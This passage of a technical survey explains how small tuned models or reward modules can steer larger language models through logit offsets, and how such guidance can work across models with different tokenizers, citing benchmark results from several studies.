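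Larger sources work better, and so do targets closer in size to the source, since the same 7B offset closed 84% of the gap for a 14B target. Unlike the Llama 2 code models, the guided models beat their tuned sources on every test, but only by a small margin. With the 7B offset, the 32B model captures about 35% of the scale gain. Its average accuracy is nearly the same as the tuned 14B model's, although the guided system runs 46 billion weights per token.

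Ouyang and colleagues expected reasoning to transfer well because reinforcement learning changes few tokens. They fed the tuned 32B model's solutions to the untuned 32B model one token at a time, and the untuned model's first choice matched 95.2% of the tokens. Many of the differences occurred where the tuned model checked its work or tried another approach. Adding the offset raised the match to 96.4%, which removed about a quarter of the disagreements.

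An 8B model's offset also raised Llama 3.1 70B from 56.1% to 82.2% on GSM8K (the arithmetic test called GSM above), but only from 5.9% to 7.1% on olympiad problems. The 8B model had been trained on GSM8K problems, which probably explains much of the difference. A 7B offset raised a 14B Qwen model's average on three coding tests from 62.1% to 66.5%. Neither experiment includes the small tuned model's own score, so neither shows whether the larger model was worth running instead.

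Offsets also transfer between models that read images. In *ProxyThinker*, Xiao, Koo and colleagues (2025) steered Qwen2.5-VL models of 32B and 72B with 7B models that had learned visual reasoning by reinforcement learning. The strongest 7B source closed between 24% and 60% of the 72B target's gap on four reasoning tests. A weaker source, which scored 25.3% on MathVision, raised the 32B target's score from 38.4% to 40.8%, just above that of a directly tuned 32B model. It lowered the 72B target's score from 38.1% to 36.2%. None of the offsets made a significant difference on MMMU, a test that depends more on knowledge.

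In an earlier experiment from the same study, Xiao and colleagues trained a 2B model on the same spatial reasoning data in two ways, by imitating examples and by reinforcement learning. The imitating model scored higher by itself, 61.0% against 58.4%. However, its offset changed a 7B target's score from 62.7% to 62.5%, while the reinforcement learning model's offset raised it to 66.3%. This is one pair of models on one benchmark, but it fits the previous section's argument that an offset suits sources tuned by reinforcement learning better than sources that imitated examples. It also suggests that a source's own score is a poor guide to the value of its offset.

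These newer results mostly concern answers that a program can mark as right or wrong. The evidence that an offset carries people's preferences about style, helpfulness or safety still comes largely from the Llama 2 generation. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) is a partial exception. It used the general post-training of a 1B model with a different tokenizer to guide Llama 3.1 8B, and the guided model outperformed both the untuned 8B model and the tuned 1B model.

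### Access to the target's logits

Proxy tuning also works with log-probabilities, which differ from the logits only by a constant at each step, but commercial services have never offered them for much of the vocabulary. When Liu, Sap and colleagues steered GPT-3 in 2021, OpenAI's API returned only the 100 most likely tokens. That was enough to reduce the chance of at least one toxic output in 25 attempts from 52% to 11%.

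GPT-3.5's interface showed Liu and colleagues only five candidate tokens and could not continue a partial answer, so they could steer only one-token answers. They used multiple-choice questions about news from after the model's training data ended. Their source was Llama 2 7B, further trained on articles they had retrieved for those same questions. This training raised the source's accuracy from 28.4% to 37.2%, and the offset raised GPT-3.5's from 54.2% to 56.5%. Some new knowledge transferred, but under conditions that favoured it.

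Access to log-probabilities has since become less reliable. On OpenAI's developer forum, *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* includes a working request for the top 20 tokens from GPT-4.1 nano, which OpenAI scheduled for shutdown in October 2026. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users obtained some log-probabilities from GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 with reasoning switched off, but requests for several alternatives per token often failed with server errors. A user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* reports that OpenAI's reasoning models have not provided log-probabilities since o1-preview. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page that lists the GPT-6 models, supported settings vary between models, particularly newer reasoning models.

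Google announced log-probabilities for Gemini on its cloud service (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*), then dropped them from newer models within about a year. When a user asked why (J_Kvt, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*), the reply was that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return them. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)* states that its OpenAI-compatible interface ignores requests for log-probabilities. In practice, then, only people who can run the target model themselves can use full proxy tuning.

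An outsider who can see only the probability of each token the target writes can still use a weaker method. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, add a fixed bias to each token's logit at every step. They learn the biases from the target's own scored answers. The token at a randomly chosen position receives credit that grows with the answer's reward. This credit is divided by the token's probability at that position so that common tokens gain no advantage. Each token's bias is the logarithm of its average credit, after some smoothing.

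This improved on the unmodified models in mathematics and reasoning, but a fixed bias can't make "check" more likely after a doubtful step without also making it more likely everywhere else. Cohen and colleagues prove that the method helps if the ideal correction is nearly the same in every context. This condition is hard to meet for long texts. With a right-or-wrong reward and 500-token answers, their guarantee no longer holds if the fixed bias is more than about 0.03 from the ideal correction, measured as a distance over the whole vocabulary. The method also requires a service that accepts logit biases, and Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface ignores those too.

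## Can a module be trained from the start to work with other models?

Most of the logit offsets in the previous section came from tuning that was meant to improve the small model itself. A developer who expects to change models can instead train a module to work with other models. Researchers have proposed several designs, which all add one number per vocabulary token to the target model's log-probabilities. The designs differ mainly in which frozen model, if any, runs beside the module during training, and this affects how well the module transfers to another model.

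### An explicit reward for every token

Portable reward tuning, the design of Chijiwa and colleagues, needs only ordinary fine-tuning data, meaning prompts with example answers. Training starts with two copies of the source base model. One stays frozen. The other becomes the reward network, and its output for each token in the vocabulary counts as that token's reward, *r*. At every position in an example answer, the system adds the rewards to the frozen model's log-probabilities, applies softmax, and computes

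loss = −log( combined probability of the example's next token ).

Training adjusts only the reward network. Each step raises the reward of the example's token and lowers the rewards of other tokens that the combined model considers likely. Chijiwa and colleagues compare this to Bradley-Terry training, with the base model's typical predictions in the role of the rejected answer. To steer a target, the system puts the target in the frozen model's place:

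guided log-probability = target log-probability + *r* − constant,

where the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The bank's example replies open with "Hello" 60% of the time and with "Hey" and "Thanks" 20% each. Its source base gives "Hey" a probability of 0.50, "Hello" 0.30 and "Thanks" 0.20. The loss is lowest when the rewards turn these probabilities into the frequencies in the examples, which takes rewards of −0.92 for "Hey", 0.69 for "Hello" and 0 for "Thanks". These rewards equal the log ratios that emulated fine-tuning would get from a tuned source. In general, with enough data and a flexible enough network, the explicit reward matches the implicit one, apart from a constant at each position.

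Portable reward tuning therefore shares the weakness of offsets from models that imitated examples, but one network now does the work of two.

For their language experiments, Chijiwa and colleagues trained on Tulu v2, a large collection of instructions with responses. They tested the guided models on GSM8K and on IFEval, which measures how precisely a model follows instructions. They moved one reward network from Llama 3.2 1B to Llama 3 8B, and another from Qwen2 0.5B to Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, so the second had to work with a newer generation as well as with larger models. They report accuracy comparable to emulated fine-tuning, as the argument above predicts, and find that the guided models benefit from the targets' greater ability. They plot the scores but don't tabulate them, so it is hard to say how much of the gap the rewards closed.

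For example, on an arithmetic problem whose answer is 21, the untuned Llama 3 8B replied only "18", while the guided model reasoned step by step and got 21. At one point in that reasoning, the untuned model's most likely next token was "33", a premature final answer, but the guided model wrote "6" and continued the calculation.

The rewards can also make a model worse. On HumanEval, a coding test, rewards from Falcon 3 1B lowered the 7B and 10B models' scores below their untuned level. Training had barely improved the 1B model's coding, so Chijiwa and colleagues think the reward network had learned little about code and only added noise. A quick way to check for this before moving a module is to test whether it improves the model it was trained on.

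The time saved by leaving out the extra network depends on that network's size. With a 7B reward network and a 13B target from the Llama 2 family, generation took 27.8 milliseconds per token, compared with 39.8 for emulated fine-tuning and 26.0 for the target alone. With a 1B reward network and an 8B target, it took 22.7 milliseconds, compared with 24.4 for emulated fine-tuning, a difference no larger than the variation in the measurements. Training is somewhat slower than ordinary fine-tuning. In an image-classification test, each batch took 151 milliseconds instead of 116, but memory use rose by only 2% because the frozen copy needs no gradients.

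Chijiwa and colleagues also tried to make the rewards flatter. They subtracted from the loss a multiple of the entropy of softmax(*r*), which is highest when every token has the same reward. A constant reward would leave any target unchanged, so flatter rewards change its predictions less. As they increased the multiple, the reward network predicted less accurately on its own, but it did no worse, and sometimes better, when combined with a target.

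This makes sense because the rewards only have to correct the target's predictions and need not contain the answer. Flattening should also limit the extreme ratios that made the bank's target overuse "Greetings". But the best multiple varied with the task and the model, and Chijiwa and colleagues do not yet consider the technique practical.

### Rewards from preference pairs

GenARM, the method of Xu and colleagues, learns from preference pairs and has no frozen model in its loss. The module is an autoregressive reward model, so its reward for an answer is the log-probability it gives that answer, log π_r(answer). Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss with a scale factor, β_r:

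loss = −log σ( β_r × [log π_r(chosen) − log π_r(rejected)] ).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) applies a similar loss to the implicit reward, which ties the result to a reference model.

Xu and colleagues prove that this form can represent the preferences given by any reward, even though log-probabilities are never positive and the probabilities of all answers must add up to 1. For any reward, subtracting the logarithm of the sum of exp(reward) over all possible answers to the prompt gives the logarithm of a valid probability distribution. The subtracted amount is the same for every answer, so the preferences stay the same. The proof concerns whole answers, so the token-by-token decoding rule still leaves out the look-ahead term.

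A less obvious drawback of doing without a frozen model is that the module can keep much of the ordinary language model it started as, because the loss only requires chosen answers to score higher than rejected ones. Suppose a module has learned nothing and predicts exactly what the target predicts. A logit offset would then be zero, but GenARM with β = 1 would square the target's probabilities and rescale them, which raises "Hey" from 0.60 to 0.78 in the bank's target. The module therefore brings some of the source's general writing patterns along with the preferences.

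Xu and colleagues tested transfer on Tulu 2, a family of instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2. They trained the module from the 7B model on UltraFeedback, a set of preference pairs, and used it to guide the 7B, 13B and 70B models. These models could already follow instructions, so the experiment tests preference transfer more directly than those that began with untuned base models.

The evaluation used the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, an automated comparison of answers, with the unguided 7B model as the opponent. The guided 7B model did better than a 7B model tuned with DPO, and the guided 13B model nearly matched its DPO counterpart. At 70B, the module closed more than 70% of the gap. When the opponent was GPT-4, the 70B figure fell to about 60% with AlpacaEval's correction for answer length and 50% without it.

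Best-of-16 with an ordinary 7B reward model also beat GenARM on the length-corrected measure when the opponent was GPT-4. Xu and colleagues attribute this to best-of-16's much shorter answers, and GenARM won when they compared the two methods directly. The size of GenARM's benefit depends on the opponent and the length correction.

The experiments also show why steering token by token needs a specially trained module. An earlier method, ARGS, uses a reward model meant for scoring whole answers. At each step it takes the ten most likely next tokens, scores the unfinished answer with each one added, and adds a multiple of that score to the token's log-probability. With the default multiple of 1.5, ARGS produced gibberish on AlpacaEval. Xu and colleagues had to lower the multiple to 0.4, which also weakened the steering.

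They suspect the cause is the reward model's unreliable scores for partial answers, particularly in long responses. If a bad score leads to an odd token, the reward model then has to score text even less like its training data.

Scoring longer continuations does not fully solve the problem, and it is slow. Transfer-Q, which generates 20 more tokens after each of ten candidates before scoring them, took about one second per token with a 7B model and a 7B reward model. GenARM took 57 milliseconds per token, and GPT-4 chose GenARM's answers in 66% of comparisons.

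### Several preferences in one module

Balancing helpfulness against harmlessness with GenARM requires a separate module for each, and every module adds a network to run. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains a single module that takes the desired balance as an input. Most of the module's weights stay fixed, and a small matrix computed from that balance adjusts the rest.

Each training step draws a random balance, such as 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.7 for harmlessness. It computes GenARM's loss separately on helpfulness pairs and harmlessness pairs, then minimises the sum of the two losses, weighted by that balance. The decoding rule stays the same.

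Lin and colleagues used a 7B module to guide Alpaca 65B and had two reward models score the answers. To measure how well the answers followed the requested balance, they multiplied each score by its requested weight, added the products and averaged the totals over different balances. The single module scored 3.46, guidance from two DPO models scored 2.94, and a pair of separately trained GenARM modules scored 1.81, the worst of the three.

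In another test, Llama 2 7B Chat took 76 milliseconds per token when guided by one 1.1B module for three preferences, compared with 95 when guided by three GenARM modules. *UniARM* also uses a single autoregressive reward model for several preferences.

### Reinforcement learning beside a frozen model

In *Universal Reasoner*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) train the module while it steers another model. A frozen 3B model and a 1B or 1.5B module together write eight answers to each maths problem, by multiplying their next-token probabilities and rescaling. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise.

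An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. In simplified form, the loss is

loss = −average of [ advantage × (current guided probability / guided probability when sampled) ],

with a limit on how much a large change in the ratio can count. Only the module's weights change.

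The frozen model affects the module's updates as well as the answers, although Kim and colleagues write that it cancels out of this ratio. Its own probabilities do cancel, but the total used for rescaling at each token depends on both networks and changes as the module changes. The module therefore learns corrections suited to that particular model.

During decoding, the system adds the module's logits to the target's. In a test with Llama models, decoding this way took 41 milliseconds per token, compared with 26 for the frozen model alone. A drafting technique reduced the time to 28 milliseconds.

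To test transfer, Kim and colleagues attached the modules to larger models without further training. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks, on which the models generated the most likely token at every step.

| Model guided | Alone | With module | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B (used in training) | 35.6 | 43.9 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 51.1 | 53.6 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (used in training) | 26.1 | 36.0 | 9.9 |
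| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7 | 35.5 | 1.8 |

The modules do transfer, but the larger models gain much less. Having less room to improve may be part of the reason, but probably not all of it, since Llama 3.1 8B starts from a lower score than Qwen2.5 3B and gains less than a quarter as much. The remaining gains are also small enough for chance to matter, because one question on AIME, a 30-question competition test, moves the average by 0.7 points. Kim and colleagues did not tune the larger models directly, so it is unknown how much of the gain from direct tuning the modules achieve.

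The gain on the 3B models is clearly larger than the effect of simply mixing two language models. When Kim and colleagues sampled tokens at a temperature of 0.6, an untrained 1.5B module raised the 3B Qwen model's average from 33.7 to 35.2, while the trained module raised it to 42.7. The trained module scored only about 33 by itself, so a module can improve another model's results without being good at the task, as with the flattened rewards of Chijiwa and colleagues.

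Under the same random sampling, the guided 3B model also beat a 3B model tuned directly by reinforcement learning, which scored 40.3. When both models always output the most likely token, the directly tuned model scored slightly higher, at 44.8 against 43.9. Kim and colleagues suggest that direct tuning made the model brittle. Another possible reason is that multiplying two similar distributions concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, so random sampling lowers the guided model's score less.

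They also report an average of 42.7 for their method and 36.3 for *RAST*, the logit-offset method of Ouyang and colleagues, with the same 3B target and 1.5B guides. The comparison puts *RAST* at a disadvantage because its offset came from a small model trained alone, while the other module was trained alongside that exact target.

Developers can combine modules by adding their logits with chosen weights. Kim and colleagues trained one module for mathematics and another for translating German into English, then used both with a model that had to solve German problems in English. One problem was about the time needed to peel and chop 60 potatoes. With the mathematics module alone, the model got the right answer, 95 minutes, but wrote in German. With the translation module alone, it wrote in English but changed the potatoes to carrots and gave the wrong answer, 6.5 minutes. When each module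 had a weight of one half, the model gave the right answer in English.

Modules can also interfere with one another. A module trained to predict hospital readmissions raised accuracy from 39.5% to 52.9%, but adding a second module, trained to predict length of stay, lowered it to 44.9%. The F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, rose slightly, from 26.8 to 28.8.

### Training against the target itself

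Consistent proxy tuning, which He, Huang and colleagues (2024) propose in *CPT*, puts the target into the training loss. It uses the same three networks as ordinary proxy tuning, but combines them during training as well as during use:

loss = −log( probability of the correct token under softmax[ small tuned + α × (large − small untuned) ] ).

Training updates only the small tuned model's weights. When α = 1, this loss equals that of portable reward tuning with the target as the frozen model and the difference between the two small models as the reward.

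He and colleagues tested the method with Llama 2 7B and 13B on six tasks, including trivia, commonsense questions and sorting news by topic.

| Model | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 13B untuned | 54.9 |
| 7B tuned, alone | 70.6 |
| 13B with ordinary proxy tuning | 70.6 |
| 13B with consistent proxy tuning | 73.0 |
| 13B tuned directly | 76.5 |

Ordinary proxy tuning closes 73% of the gap, and the consistent version closes 84%. The difference matters more when the tuned 7B model is the baseline, because ordinary proxy tuning then captures none of the larger model's benefit, while the consistent version captures about 40%.

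The bank's greetings show why, and also how fitting a module to one target can make it worse for the next. The bank's target opens with "Hello" only 10% of the time, and the ordinary offset raised this to 27% when the examples required 60%. A module trained beside the target would learn to multiply the probability of "Hello" by 6, that of "Hey" by 1/3 and that of "Thanks" by 2/3, which gives exactly the right frequencies. But if the bank then moved this module to a model with the source base's greeting frequencies, including "Hello" 30% of the time, the same factors would produce "Hello" in 86% of replies.

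Training also requires the large model's logits for the entire vocabulary at every training token. *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* objects that this means frequent, expensive queries. However, as He and colleagues point out, a developer can compute the frozen models' logits once and store them. At two bytes per logit, Llama 2's 32,000-token vocabulary takes 64 gigabytes per million training tokens, which is manageable for tasks with short answers but awkward for long conversations.

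### What each design needs from the target

| Design | Frozen model in the training loss | Networks run per token | Access to the target during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable reward tuning | Source base | 2 | None |
| GenARM, with one preference | None | 2 | None |
| Universal Reasoner | A smaller model | 2 | None |
| Consistent proxy tuning | The target and a small untuned model | 3 | Logits for every training token |

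During use, all four designs need the target's next-token probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which excludes most commercial models. They also need the module and the target to share that vocabulary. He et al. note that the two can belong to different families, as long as each output position stands for the same token in both.

The need for a shared vocabulary limits how far such modules can solve the problem of ageing base models. Llama 3, for example, has a new tokenizer, so a reward network trained on Llama 2 does not fit it. Chijiwa and colleagues succeeded in upgrading from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, but those models have the same vocabulary. When Kim and colleagues attached a Llama module to a Qwen model using an approximate mapping between vocabularies, the Qwen model's average score fell from 35.6 to 18.3.

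## What happens when the two models use different tokenizers?

The designs in the previous section work only when the module and the target share a vocabulary, and models from different developers rarely do. How much this matters depends on what the module returns.

A whole-answer reward model is unaffected because it reads plain text. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) uses the likelihood that a second model gives to an answer as the reward, and its whole-answer version needs no alignment between tokenizers for the same reason. A process reward model is also unaffected if its steps end at a recognisable place in the text, such as a line break. A value function can read an unfinished answer as text, but the answer may stop partway through one of the module's tokens. Autoregressive reward models and logit offsets are the hardest to move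 because they return a score for every entry in a vocabulary that the target model doesn't use.

### Templates, stop tokens and half-written words

Converting everything to text leaves some difficulties, even for modules that read text. Chat models mark the start and end of each turn with special tokens, and every model family arranges these tokens in its own format, called a chat template. A module has learned from conversations in its own template, so the system has to extract the plain conversation and reformat it for each model.

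Stop tokens, which end an answer, contain no text, so comparing text cannot match them. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for distillation, in which a student model writes answers and learns to match a teacher model's next-token probabilities at each step. The teacher takes the place of the preference module and the student is the target model, although the student learns all of the teacher's behavior, not just its preferences. The method lists every stop token in each model's settings and chat template, then counts the probability of any teacher stop token towards the student's stop token. With Qwen3-32B as the teacher, the share of the student's answers to competition problems that reached the length limit fell from 97% to 34%, while other methods left it between 49% and 62%.

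Prompts that end partway through a word cause a less obvious problem. If a prompt ends with "Hello wor", OLMo 2 1B's tokenizer splits it into "Hello" and " wor", and the model gives "ld" a probability of about 0.0005. After "Hello" alone, it gives " world" a probability of 0.03, so adding three correct letters makes the right word about sixty times less likely. In the training data, " world" was always a single token, so the model was never trained on " wor" followed by "ld".

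*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* measured the effect on English text cut off at random points. The model's most likely continuation began with the correct character only 29% of the time. Deleting the last token and letting the model rewrite it raised this to 72%, and an exact method reached 82%. A value function that scores an answer after each of the target's tokens will often have to score such fragments. Scoring only at the ends of words avoids most of them in English, but not in Chinese or Japanese, where one token can cover several words.

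### One year, two tokenizers

Suppose the bank's source model tends to date letters 2025, and the bank has tuned it to write 2026. The source's tokenizer has a single token for each year. Where the year comes in the letter, the model's probabilities are as follows.

| Next token | Untuned source | Tuned source | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2026" | 0.20 | 0.60 | 3 |
| "2025" | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
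| Anything else | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |

The target model writes "2026" as two tokens, "202" and "6". A map that pairs only identical tokens finds no "2026" in the target's vocabulary, so the factor of 3 is lost. The source's vocabulary may also contain "202", but the source would almost never write it here, so the ratio for "202" would compare two tiny, unreliable probabilities. Once the target has written "202", the "Hello wor" problem arises for the source, because its training data never had "202" followed by a separate "6".

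The chain rule of probability recovers the preference. The probability of writing "2026" equals the probability of beginning with "202" multiplied by the probability of continuing with "6". Both of the source's year tokens begin with "202", so the probability of "202" is the sum of their probabilities, which is 0.90 before and after tuning. Dividing each year's probability by 0.90 gives the probability of its last digit after "202".

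| Target's token | Untuned source | Tuned source | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "202" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 |
| "6" after "202" | 0.22 | 0.67 | 3 |
| "5" after "202" | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.43 |

The offset now has no effect on "202" and acts on the last digit, which determines the year the target generates. The two ratios for "2026" still multiply to 3.

In the opposite case, the source splits the year into "202" and "6" while the target has a single token for it. A map that uses only the source's next token gets the ratio for "202", which is 1, and again loses the preference. The chain rule gives 0.90 × 0.67 = 0.60 for the tuned source, but the system must run the source a second time, after "202", to get the second factor. Doing this for every multi-part token in a large vocabulary would take a lot of computation.

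Wang and colleagues ran into this problem with the marker that ends a model's reasoning before its final answer. The marker is one token for their student and three for the teacher. When they looked only at the teacher's next token, the marker's probability came out near zero, which would have trained the student never to stop reasoning. They instead multiply the teacher's probabilities for the three tokens. This needs no extra runs, because the teacher has already scored the whole marker in the student's output.

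### How many tokens match

*XBRIDGE* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for passing information between models of different families and counts the tokens that Qwen2.5 shares with two other models.

| | Llama 3.1 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary size | 128,256 | 32,768 |
| Tokens also in Qwen2.5's vocabulary | 109,566 (85.4%) | 10,566 (32.2%) |
| Share of tokens in running text with a direct match | 97.1% | 87.8% |
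| Typical failures | Numbers of several digits | Words and proper nouns |

Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 share 109,566 tokens, which is 72% of Qwen2.5's 151,665 tokens and 64% of the distinct tokens across both vocabularies. The overlap is higher in running text because common tokens are more likely to be in both vocabularies. Vocabulary overlap does not predict whether guidance between model families will succeed.

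The tokens without a match are often important. Llama 3.1 has a single token for "199", which Qwen2.5 splits into three single-digit tokens. Mistral 7B has single tokens for "century" and "Angeles", while Qwen2.5 splits "century" into "cent" and "ury" and "Angeles" into "An", "ge" and "les".

Sreenivas, Hanasoge and colleagues (2026) show in *X-Token* how much missing number tokens can hurt performance. When they distilled Qwen3 4B into Llama 3.2 1B, all 1,100 of Llama's two- and three-digit number tokens lacked a counterpart. With an existing method, GOLD, the student scored 2.56% on GSM8K, compared with 12.89% after distillation from a weaker teacher with the same tokenizer. GOLD pairs unmatched tokens by probability, so "201" might be paired with an unrelated symbol. It also raises the probabilities of matched tokens in a softmax over the whole vocabulary, which lowers the probabilities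 of unmatched ones.

### Approximate maps

The simplest remedy is to replace each unmatched token with the token in the other tokenizer's vocabulary whose spelling is closest, measured by the number of characters to insert, delete or change. *TITOK* (Jung and Kim, 2025), which presents a method for moving fine-tuning between models, uses such a map in one of its baselines, pairing "gets" with "get" and "immediately" with "immediate". A developer computes the map once for each pair of tokenizers, and using it adds almost no computation at run time.

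An English word is often still recognizable after a small change in spelling, but changing one digit of a number makes it a different number. The three-digit numbers "202", "206", "226" and "026" are all one deletion away from "2026". Even if the map sends both of the bank's years to "202", it combines their probabilities there and provides nothing for the last digit. A rough map between vocabularies may also partly explain why the Llama module in the previous section made a Qwen model worse at mathematics.

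Sreenivas and colleagues use a weighted map instead. They split the unmatched token's text with the other model's tokenizer and spread its probability over the parts, giving each part a tenth of the weight of the one before. For example, "201" becomes about 90% "2", 9% "0" and 1% "1". The first part gets the most weight because it is the token the other model would have to generate next. At most four parts keep any weight, which keeps the map small. Training can adjust the weights.

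With an OLMo 2 1B student and a Qwen3 4B teacher, this reached 32.8% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 4.1% for GOLD. But when the teacher was Phi-4-mini, whose vocabulary includes all of Llama's two- and three-digit numbers, a method that kept one-to-one pairs averaged 1.7 points higher than the weighted map. Sreenivas and colleagues recommend choosing between the two methods by checking whether the tokens that matter for the task have a match. A developer could run the same check before moving a preference module, since it requires only the two vocabularies.

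### Sharing scores between overlapping tokens

When the answer already exists, the system can line up the two sets of tokens by the characters they cover. Gorbett and Shirazi divide each of the scoring model's log-probabilities among the target's tokens in proportion to the characters they share:

score of target token *t* = Σ (share of module token *s*'s characters that lie in *t*) × log-probability of *s*.

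Suppose the target model's tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un" and "happiness", and the module's splits it into "unhappi" and "ness". (The published example gives the module's first token as "unhappy", but "unhappy" and "ness" don't spell "unhappiness".) If the module gives its two tokens log-probabilities of −3.5 and −0.2, "un" receives two sevenths of −3.5, or −1.0, because it covers two of the seven letters in "unhappi". "Happiness" receives the remaining −2.5 plus the −0.2 from "ness", or −2.7. The target's tokens total −3.7, the same as the module's.

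Gorbett and Shirazi reject averaging because it would make the total score depend on how finely the module splits the text. A target token that covers three module tokens would get only a third of their combined score. Jung and Kim average in this situation, but they transfer marks for whether each token is worth training on, and the sum of those marks doesn't need to be preserved.

The character rule preserves the total but can assign credit to the wrong tokens. For the bank's year, the log of the ratio is log 3, or 1.10. The rule gives 0.82 to "202" and 0.27 to "6", because "202" has three of the four characters. The chain rule gives 0 to "202" and 1.10 to "6". In reinforcement learning, the character rule would therefore reward the target mainly for "202", which it would have written for either year.

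The rule requires only one pass of the module over each answer and some bookkeeping. However, it scores only the tokens that the target has written, not the alternatives, so it can provide rewards for training but can't steer the target's next token.

### Combining two vocabularies

Steering requires both models to score the same set of candidates. The simplest method is to combine the two vocabularies and give each model a probability of zero for tokens it lacks. Another is to keep only the tokens both models have and rescale their probabilities. Both methods take little computation but lose information. In the bank's case, "2026" has a probability of zero in the target and would disappear.

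A better way is to convert each model's predictions into predictions over the common tokens without changing the text it would produce. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) does this by applying the calculation from the second year table to the entire vocabulary. At each step, the system runs the model once on the text so far and adds the probability of each original token to the first common token in its spelling. It also keeps track of original tokens that are only partly written. For example, after it writes "202", it counts the probability of "2026" towards "6".

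The conversion is exact if the model never writes a token sequence that its tokenizer would not produce, such as "202" followed by "6" in the source. Real models occasionally do. The exact calculation is also too slow, so Chijiwa and colleagues consider only the 300 most likely tokens at each step. This hardly matters in practice. When they restricted Qwen2.5 3B to tokens of at most four bytes (a byte is one unaccented letter or digit, or part of another character), its GSM8K accuracy was 71.4%, against 71.3% for the original. Simply deleting the longer tokens cut accuracy to 23.7%.

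They then combined Qwen2.5 3B with Falcon3 7B by multiplying the two models' probabilities. The models share 63,552 tokens, fewer than half of either vocabulary.

| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B alone | 71.3 | 27.9 | 37.7 |
| Falcon3 7B alone | 76.7 | 26.1 | 42.7 |
| Union of vocabularies | 27.6 | 19.6 | 1.9 |
| Common tokens, others deleted | 24.9 | 21.7 | 2.1 |
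| Lossless reduction to common tokens | 81.1 | 30.3 | 42.0 |
| Lossless reduction to single bytes | 82.5 | 30.7 | 41.2 |

Using the union of the two vocabularies probably does about as badly as deleting the tokens they don't share because, when the system multiplies the two models' probabilities, a zero from either model rules a token out. Lossless reduction to the common tokens is nearly as accurate as reduction to single bytes, and it is faster because each step can produce several characters.

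This experiment combined two general-purpose models, but a preference module could use the same conversion. An autoregressive reward model is already a probability distribution over tokens, so the system can convert it directly. For a logit offset, the system would convert the tuned and untuned models separately and then take the difference. The rewards from portable reward tuning are harder to convert because they aren't probabilities. The reward for "202" depends on the probability the source base assigned to each year, so the system would have to run the source base too, and the design would lose its advantage of needing only two networks.

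"Lossless" also applies to each model separately, not to the combination. Suppose the target gives 2026 a probability of 0.3, 2025 0.6 and everything else 0.1. Applying the bank's ratios to whole years and rescaling once gives 2026 a probability of 0.72. Applying them to "202" and then to the last digit gives 0.70, because the rescaling happens at each step. The difference comes from the missing look-ahead term in the theory of guidance, and its effect depends on where the common vocabulary divides the text.

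### One byte at a time

All text is stored as bytes, and there are only 256 possible bytes, so they can serve as a common vocabulary for any two models. ByteSampler, the method in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, keeps a small tree of the token sequences that could produce the text so far. For each possible next byte, it adds up the probabilities of the sequences that would produce it. After "202", the tree for the bank's source includes "2026" and "2025", whose probabilities count towards "6" and "5" respectively.

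The tree stays small because ByteSampler discards sequences that the tokenizer would never produce, which it can find by checking neighbouring tokens in pairs. Using the tree once, to continue a prompt that ends partway through a word, takes an average of 0.72 extra tokens of computation, whereas listing every possible sequence would take about 2 × 10^30. The conversion also raised OLMo 2 1B's prediction loss on English text only slightly, from 0.85 to 0.87 bits per character.

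Generating a whole answer this way is slow because each of the three networks in a logit offset takes a step for every character instead of every token, and an English token contains about 4.5 characters. ByteSampler works with the byte-level tokenizers of most current open models, but older formats such as Mistral 7B's need extra handling.

This method allowed a test of a logit offset between model families. The test took the offset from OLMo 2 1B and its Instruct version and applied it to the untuned Llama 3.1 8B. The Instruct model received each prompt in its own chat template, while the two untuned models received a plain question-and-answer layout, so the offset included the effects of both the template and the tuning.

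| Test (%) | Llama 3.1 8B alone | OLMo 2 1B Instruct alone | Llama 3.1 8B with offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected win rate | 0.88 ± 0.18 | 33.5 ± 0.9 | 33.5 ± 0.9 |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 55.3 ± 2.6 | 51.9 ± 2.7 | 76.6 ± 2.2 |
| MMLU, accuracy | 27.8 ± 0.7 | 35.2 ± 0.8 | 59.5 ± 0.8 |

The accompanying text describes the guided model as consistently better than the small tuned model, but the table gives them identical scores on AlpacaEval. If this isn't a copying error, the target's extra size didn't improve the score on the only test that measures which answers a judge prefers. That would fit Mitchell and colleagues' earlier finding that helpfulness depends mostly on the model that was tuned.

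On GSM8K, the guided model scored more than 20 points above either model alone, a much larger benefit from size than in the Llama 2 experiments. Much of the gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, may come from answering in the right format, because the untuned model's 27.8% is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The experiment did not include a directly tuned Llama 3.1 8B, so the share of the gap between the untuned and directly tuned models that guidance closed is unknown.

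### Does aligning more tokens give a better signal?

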